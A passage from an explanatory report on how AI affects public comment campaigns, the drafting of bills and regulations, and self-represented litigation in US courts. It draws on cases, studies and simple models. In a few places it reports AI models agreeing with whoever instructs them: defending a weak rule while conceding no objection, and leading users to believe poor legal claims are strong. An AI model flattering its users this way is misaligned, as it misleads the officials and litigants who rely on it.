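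Parts of the campaign were probably lawful. A consultant can generally pay a company to contact residents, offer them a draft letter and send it once they agree, and advocacy groups of all kinds do this. Such a campaign may still be astroturfing, which means presenting a paid campaign as the spontaneous view of ordinary citizens. But sending letters in people's names without their permission could be fraud or identity theft. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica, reports that 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to find out whether anyone had broken the law. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in spring 2026.

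It isn't certain that AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger confirms that CiviClick offers AI tools for personalising messages but denies using them in this campaign. Advocates for the rules doubt the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district did not reach a definite conclusion. Who paid for the campaign, and how much, is also unknown.

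The effect on the vote is just as hard to establish. Klink claimed in a sponsored article that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but a consultant benefits from such claims. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly had some influence. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, many of the roughly 250 people at the meeting had concerns about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so even a small effect could have been decisive, but nobody can say whether it was without knowing what changed individual members' minds.

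A similar campaign took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering when to start phasing out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a software company that uses AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that this company sent regulators at least 85 letters. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found at least ten people who had not agreed to the letters sent in their names. In the spring of 2026, the regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. Lobbying records show that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of that year, though the Council has not explained what the money was for. If as few as 85 letters helped delay the rule, then seeming to come from worried residents mattered more than AI's ability to write thousands of them.

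### What counts in federal rulemaking

US federal agencies have to follow a more formal process called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to send "data, views, or arguments", considers what it receives and then publishes a final rule. Courts expect the agency to answer every significant comment. One comment with a new fact can legally matter more than a million copies of a slogan, and *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they get.

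Marcum and Paine found that regulations.gov, a website that more than 200 agencies use, published an average of about 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A few proposals attract most of the comments. AI can't explain the whole increase, because much of it came before good language models were widely available.

*Public Pressure*, a study of mass comments to agencies, argues that organisations arrange nearly all of them as part of wider lobbying efforts, often to attract attention and build strength for later fights. So a large number of comments can have political effects even though the number has no formal weight. Journalists may report it, and members of Congress may then ask the agency about the rule.

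Mass comments used to be easy to recognise because many repeated the same text, but a language model could word each one differently. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. A campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of them, and one college student who supported it used a script to send 7 million. According to Kreps and Kriner, only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent.

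In 2026, a website loophole much simpler than AI misled the press about the number of comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone who attached a file to a comment could say it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to the public total. When they tried this on one proposal, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

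The flaw affected reporting on a plan by the White House's Office of Management and Budget to give political appointees more control over research grants. McKenzie (2026), writing for the American Institute of Physics, reported 496,769 comments, and *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) lists the *New York Times* among the outlets that reported 500,000. The agency has posted 164,654. In September 2026, the General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question from the form and labeled the total more clearly, but it did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for one type of aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

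Although the inflated figure exaggerated the size of the response, most comments did oppose the plan. Tech Policy Press analysed about 51,000 of the posted comments and found that 94 percent were opposed and only about 16 percent were form letters. Agencies can also have innocent reasons for posting fewer comments than they receive. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

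### What happens when letters become cheap

An invented example shows how much depends on whether officials count letters. Residents send 5,000 letters without pay. An industry group spends $100,000 on a campaign that costs $20 a letter, so it also gets 5,000. AI then cuts the price to $0.50 a letter, and the residents raise $2,000 to buy letters of their own.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
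| Price of a paid letter | $20 | $0.50 |
| Residents' letters | 5,000 unpaid | 5,000 unpaid and 4,000 paid |
| Industry's letters | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Residents' share | 50% | About 4% |

Economists often treat lobbying as a contest, using a model associated with Gordon Tullock. If the residents send x letters and the industry sends y, the residents' chance of winning is:

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent r describes how strongly officials respond to volume. When r is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the letters, so the residents' chance falls from 50 percent to about 4 percent. When r is 0.5, officials partly discount large numbers, and the residents' chance falls to 17.5 percent. When r is 0, officials ignore volume, and the residents' chance stays at 50 percent.

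In this model, cheaper letters don't automatically favour the industry. Suppose both sides paid for all their letters, had the same amount at stake and could spend as much as they liked. If the price of a letter fell to a fortieth of its earlier level, each side would send 40 times as many, so officials would have more to read but neither side would gain.

The residents lose in the example because their main resource was unpaid time. Matching their 5,000 letters would have cost the industry $100,000 at $20 a letter, but costs only $2,500 at $0.50. Having the same AI tools helps the residents only a little, since they would need another $95,500 to get back to half of the letters. If volunteers could use free AI tools to send many more letters each, they might catch up, but officials would then learn even less from the count about how many people cared.

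The effect disappears if officials weigh only distinct arguments. If the industry and the residents each make four good points, the two sides count equally even if the industry repeats its points 200,000 times. Federal agencies are supposed to work more like this. Elected officials have more reason to count comments because they want to know what voters think, so mass commenting is probably a greater danger in local boards and state legislatures. Lobbyists are shifting their attention toward the states. In FiscalNote's survey, 63 percent of respondents worked mainly at state level, up from 24 percent a year earlier, although a different mix of respondents may explain part of the change.

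There is good evidence that arguments in public comments reach federal rules, so well-aimed comments are worth writing. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies since 2016 and used AI to match them with changes in the rules. Among comments linked to provisions that an agency had revised, about 11 percent had wording that appeared directly in the final text, compared with 26 percent for provisions that an agency had added. The substance of some other comments appeared in different words. These percentages leave out the many comments that the researchers could not link to any change, and similar wording doesn't prove that a particular comment caused the change.

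AI models were not especially good at suggesting how proposed rules should change. When Spangher and colleagues asked them to do this, only 18 to 30 percent of their feedback matched points people had made in real comments. The models' criticisms were broad, cited fewer sources and drew less on experience of the problem than people's did. Most models also agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions, and telling them to take on different personas did not remove the skew. If citizens let AI decide what to say, their comments may therefore move towards views that officials already hear from better-organised groups.

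The test doesn't measure how well AI argues for a client who knows what it wants. The filter company's agents would have its cost records, test results and clear instructions, and they could search the draft rule for every weak point. The regulator could protect the parents from 200,000 copies of the same complaint by ignoring repeated comments, but it would still have to answer 40 separate objections, each with its own evidence, and the retired chemist would have to find time to read them.

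## What changes when AI drafts bills and regulations?

Officials have also started to use AI, both to read what lobbyists and citizens send them and to write laws. Whoever writes the first draft of a law has considerable power over it, because later readers mostly correct the text in front of them. Suppose the first draft of the lead rule defines a filter as a device attached to a tap. The rule would then not cover filter jugs, and a reviewer who is busy checking the testing schedule may never think of them. The draft also sets defaults, such as whether companies must test every year unless the regulator excuses them, or only when the regulator asks. If the regulator had only two inspectors, the second option could lead to much less testing.

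Wade Ballou headed the House of Representatives' Office of Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for members, from 2016 to 2024. He expects AI to miss the difference between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). If Congress wanted to give families $1,000 towards replacing lead pipes, a credit, a deduction or a grant could each look right to someone skimming the bill. A credit would cut a family's taxes by up to $1,000, while a deduction of the same size would save a family taxed at 12 percent only $120. A grant would also reach families who owe no income tax.

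Ward Hussey was the House's main tax drafter for much of the period after the Second World War. Members first agreed on a policy in ordinary language, and Hussey questioned their staff about its consequences and the alternatives before he wrote the legal text. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee began to require legislative language before it met, so a text could exist before anyone had settled what it should do. AI takes this further, since a staff member can now use it to turn an idea into a full bill without anyone asking about the consequences or alternatives.

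### From an idea to a bill

A House bill usually starts with a member's staff, a committee or an outside group. They send an idea or a rough text to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers put it into legal form. After a member introduces the bill, a committee may hold hearings and amend it. The full House may amend it again before voting, and the Senate has to pass the same text before it goes to the president.

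AI can now help with every step before the vote. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes staff who use chatbots to suggest witnesses, write hearing questions and draft amendments. In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill whose summary still contained the words "Claude responded". Luna replied that most staff use AI. House guidance lets staff use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it. Nobody the reporters asked could name a staff member whom Congress had disciplined for breaking its AI rules, and many staff didn't know the rules. Wilson (2026) told a House committee that staff at every training session on Capitol Hill had been unsure what they were allowed to do.

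Politico interviewed eight current and former officials and reported in August 2026 that AI-drafted bills were overloading the Office of Legislative Counsel (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*). Congressional staff and outside groups send the office text from Claude and ChatGPT, and one person who has advised the office said that its lawyers take longer to fix this text than to write a bill from scratch. The mistakes are often small but important. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (2026) mentions wrong citations of earlier statutes and definitions of "state" that cover only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal programme. Staff who draft with AI also learn less about the issue, so they may be less able to tell the lawyers what the bill should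 do.

The office had little time to spare even before this. According to Stan, who cites its March 2026 testimony to Congress, it had 78 attorneys and 23 support staff. In the previous two-year Congress, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. With around 70 attorneys, that is about three drafts per attorney every two working days. The office has hired quickly, but average experience has fallen by 22 percent since the 116th Congress, which began in 2019, and 58 percent of the attorneys have served less than ten years.

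These figures don't show how much of the pressure comes from AI. The office's head reported in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) that requests rose 72 percent in the first 60 days of the new Congress, compared with the same period two years earlier. Stan gives a later increase of only 5.7 percent, so much of the early surge may have been work that arrived sooner than usual. The claim about repair times comes from interviews with people who know the work well, not from a timed comparison.

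Burke's office has also created a "formatting only" track for clients who already have a text and want it laid out correctly without legal review. This frees lawyers for bills whose sponsors want advice, but a fluent AI draft could reach the House without the office checking its substance. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Vermont state legislator Monique Priestley similarly worries that a lobbyist could give AI-written language directly to a committee chair, and that it could become law without a lawyer having read it. Priestley knew of no case where this had happened.

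Many legislators rely on summaries instead of reading whole bills, so mistakes in summaries matter too. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, spent two years testing six AI models on about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports that less than 3 percent of the summaries met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Newer models would probably do better, and a summary could fail for clumsy wording as well as for a serious error. But given this result, relying on an AI summary instead of the bill is risky, especially if a lobbyist has hidden a small change in the bill's text.

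So far, there is little sign that AI has changed what members of Congress propose. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* found that members' offices had adopted AI widely, but that their bills were no different ideologically and they were no more productive. AI-written speeches, however, were substantially more socially progressive, even after Decker allowed for the speaker's ideology. The finding on bills is reassuring about the broad direction of policy, but it is less informative about details such as whether filter jugs count as filters, which could matter a great deal to a company without moving a bill left or right.

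### From a statute to a regulation

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency. The agency's staff choose between options and write a proposed rule, with a preamble that explains their reasons. The White House's regulatory office reviews important proposals before the agency publishes them for public comment. Opponents can challenge the final rule in court.

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google Gemini to write rules. At a demonstration the previous month, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days. According to meeting notes, Zerzan said "We're flooding the zone" and wanted rules that were "good enough"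 rather than perfect or even very good.

During the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Agencies use the preamble to a rule to show that they have considered the evidence, yet the presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of President Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer people were left to catch mistakes.

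It is unclear how far the department has carried out the plan. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the department was using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their tone. It is not publicly known whether Gemini has written any rule now in force. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), Jordan Ascher of the legal group Governing for Impact says advocates should press the department to disclose when it uses AI.

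An earlier, even more ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which led the administration's cost-cutting. In 2025, it proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review each proposal and 0.01 seconds to review each public comment, or less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments. The expected flood of repeals had not reached the White House's regulatory office when Ascher and Lewis wrote *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*.

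Both plans carry a legal risk. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its evidence. An invented study or a misread statute could be enough for a court to do so. Agencies must also explain and defend any mathematical model they use, and Ascher and Lewis argue that the same should apply to language models. An agency would then have to say how it chose the model, what instructions it gave and how it checked the answers. One federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may violate the duty to consider comments, and an AI summary could be skewed too.

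No court has yet settled whether an official may simply approve a rule that AI wrote. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the US trade union federation, warns that judges may struggle to review a decision if nobody can explain how the AI reached it. But judges mainly examine an agency's published reasons and seldom ask how officials reached them. Courts are therefore better at catching careless AI-written rules than at making sure that people decide. If a rule's preamble is accurate and answers every objection, a court might uphold the rule without learning that no person had thought it through.

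### Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Britain

In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed the law unanimously, and Rosário revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT had added a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter, and if the city missed it, the owner would not have to pay for water. Rosário hadn't asked for the deadline, but he liked it and kept it. The council could have removed it and chose not to, so the law was still a human decision. But a city with fewer repair crews might have preferred a different remedy, which the councillors would have had to think of themselves.

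The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and data on public services. The system would track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster, but the figure did not come from a test. The national council can advise on laws but not block them, so citizens had little formal influence over lawmaking even before AI.

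Britain has tested AI on public consultations rather than on the text of laws. The government's tool, Consult, suggests the main themes in the responses, officials check them, and the tool then sorts each response by theme. It was first used in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The British government reported that the results were nearly identical to those of officials who did the same work. It later said that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts had spent 22 hours checking the results, an average of less than two seconds per response.

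These tests are good evidence that AI can show what most people are writing about, but weaker evidence that it will notice one unusual point. If Consult put the retired chemist's comment under "concerns about safety" with 3,000 others, the ranking of themes would be correct, but the official might never learn that the proposed lead test gives wrong readings in hard water. That may be acceptable for a British minister who wants to know what people think, but a US agency has to answer every significant comment and could lose in court for missing this one.

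### When AI writes the comments, the summary and the rule

Together, these uses could form a closed loop in which a company's AI comments on a proposed rule, the agency's AI summarises the comments, another model revises the rule and writes the replies, and an official signs the result. Justin Ubert, a technology official at the Department of Transportation, has predicted that people will eventually monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Each stage already exists somewhere, at least as a trial, but there is no documented case of the whole loop running with a signature as the only human involvement.

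| Stage | What AI can do | How a person can still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Find weak points and write objections | Decide what to ask for and add first-hand experience |
| Sorting | Group and summarise comments | Read unusual comments in full and look for omissions |
| Drafting | Write the rule and its preamble | Choose between options before a text exists |
| Replying | Answer each objection | Accept an objection and change the rule |
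| Signing | Recommend approval | Refuse, or send the draft back |

People probably have the most influence before drafting begins, when they can still decide whether jugs belong in the rule or whether small firms should pay for tests. An official who receives a finished rule with 200 polished replies can correct a sentence in minutes, but reopening one of those choices could take months. AI also tends to agree with the person instructing it. If an official asks it to defend a weak rule, it may answer every objection without suggesting that any of them is right.

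AI's work is harder to check on some tasks than on others. Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), advises agencies not to use AI where checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can quickly see whether AI has understood one court case, but can't easily confirm that a rule fits all relevant cases. Summaries of public comments may have the same problem, because someone would have to read all 10,000 comments to be sure that a summary of them left nothing out. An agency could instead test the tool on old rules whose comments its staff have already read, or compare the summary with a sample of new comments. A sample would reveal frequent mistakes but could easily miss the omission of a single important comment.

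People also tend to trust automated advice, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a step that the instruments showed was wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

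Research on public officials is less worrying. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually cautious, because their experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which a Dutch algorithm had helped to accuse innocent parents of benefit fraud. The findings also don't rule out that people trust both kinds of advice too much.

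None of these experiments asked people to review a long legal draft. That may be harder than the flying task, in which a careful student could see from the instruments that the aid was wrong. Nothing in a draft rule shows that filter jugs are missing, so reviewers have to think of jugs themselves, and they may be less likely to do so if they haven't struggled with a draft. The law professor Bridget Dooling says that people who skip the writing can easily skip the thinking. If officials gradually lose this skill, as Park and colleagues' model predicts for heavy users of AI, a requirement for human review will protect less than it seems to.

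### What lawmakers could gain

Human drafting has never been as careful as Hussey's example suggests. The law professor Ryan Calo says in McQue's article that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. Agencies have also long delegated reading comments. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in the Government Executive article that, before computers could do it, contractors photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces. AI that reads every comment could be better than exhausted staff who skim them, especially if it points staff to unusual ones.

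Understaffed legislatures have the most to gain from AI. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses it for research, speeches, letters to constituents and bills. In Vermont, Priestley used AI to see how other states protect the data they hold. It pointed to a California law, which became the model for a Vermont bill after Priestley contacted a digital rights group about it. Legislators without such help may have to rely on lobbyists for research, and sometimes for wording. AI could therefore make some lawmakers more independent of organised interests, which is the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

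However, the lawmakers would rely more on AI companies, which have their own interests in legislation. Priestley worries that a company could adjust its model to favour rules that suit it. When Priestley asked a model about the harms of AI, it described them, but a bias in how it worded definitions would be much harder to notice. Calo worries instead that models trained on existing laws may steer legislators towards what others have already done. If thousands of legislators used the same few models, they might all start from similar drafts, and an unwise definition could spread across many states without anyone lobbying for it.

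Faster drafting could let an agency ban a dangerous product sooner, but it could also let the agency repeal a popular protection before its supporters had time to organise. Consistency is a clearer benefit. The House's Comparative Print Suite is a program that shows how a bill would change existing law. If it can't locate where a change belongs, it returns an error rather than a guess, so a person knows where to look.

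AI could also ask questions before it writes anything, as Hussey did. TaxProf Blog suggests using it in a repeated back-and-forth with legislators and experts instead of having it turn an idea directly into a bill. For the lead rule, it might ask whether jugs count as filters, who should pay for the tests and what happens to filters already on sale. Legislators would have to answer these questions themselves, which takes longer than 20 minutes. They could also ask the parents the same questions before anyone had a draft to defend.

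## What does AI-assisted litigation do to the courts?

Judges also make law. When the filter company sues over the lead rule, a judge has to decide which steps the regulator should have taken. If an appeals court sides with the company, the courts under it must follow that reading of the law in later cases, including cases about car seats or pesticides. Rulings by trial judges don't bind other judges, but lawyers cite them and judges often follow them.

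A lawsuit can also change what people do even if no court rules on it. If getting a weak suit dismissed would cost a town $30,000 in legal fees, the town may settle for $10,000 instead. The settlement sets no precedent, but after paying for several, the town may drop the policy that provoked the suits.

### Why it helps to sue often

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, such as insurers and government agencies, from one-shotters, such as someone suing after a car accident. Repeat players keep specialist lawyers, know the court staff, spread their costs over many cases and can lose some without serious harm. They can also "play for rules" by settling cases that might set a precedent against them and fighting those that might set a favorable one. One-shotters usually care more about their own compensation, so they tend to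 accept a good offer even if a ruling would have helped thousands of others.

Suppose 20 customers sue a company over the same clause in its contract, and judges would side with the customer in 12 of the cases. If the company could tell which 12, it could settle those and fight the other eight. Later courts would find eight rulings for the company and none against it, although judges would have sided with the customer in most of the 20 cases. Real companies can't predict judges this well, and some customers refuse to settle. But the method is lawful, and it works better when a company has more cases to choose from.

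AI that makes filing almost free would help one-shotters with the first of these advantages, since they could get legal research and drafting without a specialist. It wouldn't let someone with a single claim accept a loss today in return for a better rule later. Repeat players could run many more cases and use AI to study how each judge has ruled. They would still have to pay court fees, attend hearings and risk penalties for frivolous claims. A person or company would also have to bring each case, because AI agents can't sue in their own name.

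People who rarely go to court can also organise to shape the law. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, spent years choosing cases that would build towards it. An advocacy group could now use AI to search thousands of complaints about lead pipes for the one most likely to set a useful precedent.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

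The best evidence so far on the effects of AI-assisted drafting comes from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11 percent involved a self-represented ("pro se") litigant, meaning someone without a lawyer. That share rose to 14.5 percent in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly level.

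Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases almost doubled, while cases with a self-represented defendant became slightly less common. The increase was largest in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases, which need long expert work, hardly changed.

Courts also have more to read. Shah and Levy counted entries on the docket, the court's running list of filings, orders and hearings, in the 54 of 94 district courts with full records. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more entries per court in their first six months than before AI. Most of the increase came from the number of cases, which had nearly doubled. Entries per case rose 38 percent, compared with 23 percent in cases where the parties had lawyers,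 who can also use AI. Cases still took no longer to finish.

A model by Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, shows why cheaper drafting could bring in so many new cases. Someone has a claim worth v. Hiring a lawyer costs c and wins with probability l, while going alone takes effort worth e and wins with the lower probability s. Going alone is the best choice when:

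e/s ≤ v ≤ (c − e)/(l − s)

Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins half the time, while a person suing alone spends $600 worth of effort and wins one time in ten. People would then sue alone over claims worth between $6,000 and $11,000. If AI cut the effort to $100, the range would widen to between $1,000 and $12,250. A few people with claims above $11,000 would give up their lawyers, but most of the additional cases without lawyers would come from people with claims below $6,000 who would otherwise not have sued. This fits the steady number of cases with lawyers. Zhang and colleagues also note that household spending on legal services has stayed above its pre-pandemic trend.

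### Are AI-written complaints any better?

Two studies looked for AI-generated text in the complaints themselves. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of these complaints, so the 18 percent figure does not estimate AI use among self-represented people.

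*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other federal statutes. It looked for three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that AI models favour. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share from the later figure. That left 13.9 percent of complaints that seemed to involve AI, excluding those written on the courts' standard forms. The method would miss anyone who used AI only for research or rewrote its text.

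The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, with about 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but they did worse. Among the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those with flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the rest. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 percent of clear judgments, compared with 8.4 percent for other plaintiffs, but this difference means little because the 6.4 percent represents about three wins in 47 cases.

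Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the higher dismissal rate, though the study can't distinguish between them. Judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and AI may be better at adding citations than at drawing those facts out of the person suing. People may also bring weaker cases when drafting is easy. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so someone with a poor claim may end up thinking it is strong.

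### Did AI cause the increase?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI explains the rise. It notes that household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and that people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer either. The federal government was also doing less to enforce the law on people's behalf. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. The response also criticises AI detectors, which can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text.

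Shah and Levy concede that they have not identified a causal effect. Everyone got access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare against. But the competing explanations would produce different patterns in court records.

| Possible cause | What one would expect | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper drafting with AI | More plaintiffs, mostly in cases with simple paperwork, in most of the country | All of these; in all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded the highest earlier year |
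| Household debt | More people defending themselves against creditors | Slightly fewer self-represented defendants |
| Weaker federal enforcement | A rise starting in 2025 | A rise in the share by fiscal 2024, which continued in 2025 |

Debt could still play a part, since people also sue to stop a foreclosure or to challenge a debt collector. The decline in enforcement may have added to the 2025 increase, but it can't explain the increase in fiscal 2024, which ended four months before the new administration took office. The criticism of detectors is weaker here than for school essays. Shah and Levy's detector made only one apparent mistake in 800 older legal complaints. If it misses AI text that people have reworded, the true share is higher.

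Zhang and colleagues, who work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, tried to supply the missing comparison group. They used petitions by prisoners, who generally have little access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. This makes it less likely that a change within the courts caused the rise. But credit card debt and weaker consumer protection also affect people outside prison more than prisoners, so the comparison doesn't resolve Georgetown's main objection. Prisoners also filed most of their petitions without lawyers to begin with, so their self-represented share had little room to grow.

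A randomised trial would be the clearest test of how much of the increase AI caused. Legal aid offices could offer an AI tool to half of the people who ask about a claim and the usual leaflets to the other half, then compare how many sue and what happens to their cases. Courts could also ask everyone who files without a lawyer whether they used AI. Researchers could use the answers to compare districts where debt rose by the same amount but AI use rose by different amounts. The current evidence suggests that AI caused a substantial part of the increase, but doesn't show how much.

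State courts handle more than 90 percent of US civil cases, but there is less evidence from them. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers studied 2026 civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, and found signs of AI in more than a third. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* notes in its full title that proving it "is another matter".

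### Who has gained influence?

The measured surge comes mostly from individuals, many of them new to the courts. Cohen-Sasson found no earlier case in the sample for 79 percent of the plaintiffs with flagged complaints, compared with 70 percent of the others. This looks more like wider access to justice than AI taking over the courts. But the wider access may not have reached the poorest people, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fees the court waived fell from 42 to 36 percent.

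Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within six months, judges dismissed about 63 percent and fewer than 1 percent ended in a clear win. Cases that judges dismiss early rarely change the law. About 23 percent ended in a settlement or other negotiated outcome. That share is only slightly higher than before AI, but there were so many more cases that the number of such outcomes rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter. So more people are getting something by going to court.

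AI-assisted lawsuits can also impose costs on organisations that used to have the advantage. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers describe a wave of suits against companies that collect mortgage payments. They say the suits are full of invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defence lawyers advise companies to assess each case early to keep costs down. Shah and Levy worry most about government agencies, which can't easily hire more lawyers, and mention immigration and benefits cases. But Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share fell in both immigration and Social Security cases, which gives less cause for concern in those two areas.

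None of this supports the idea that AI already steers the law through the courts, as Kolt fears it might. However, the share of self-represented cases couldn't reveal even thousands of AI-run companies, because US federal courts require companies to have a lawyer, so their suits would count as represented cases. The number of represented cases has stayed fairly level, so there is no sign of a surge. But a company can shape the law without filing many suits if it settles the cases likely to set a bad precedent for it and appeals the ones likely to set a good one. To detect that, researchers would have to follow individual companies and compare the cases they settle with the ones they fight.

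Debt collection is a more immediate concern. Georgetown Law's response points out that a handful of companies bring most predatory debt suits in state courts, and that they often aim to win by default when the person they sue never replies. It also cites evidence that such companies have begun to use AI. These are Galanter's repeat players, and cheaper paperwork would make smaller debts worth suing over. The people they sue could use AI to write a defence, but only if they opened the letter and knew they had to answer it.

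### How judges and arbitrators use AI

AI makes court filings cheaper to prepare, but judges' time costs as much as before. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). Only Congress can create new permanent federal judgeships in the US, and it has added few since 1990. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy suggests letting judges use AI for routine work while people still decide the cases. Shah and Levy also raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

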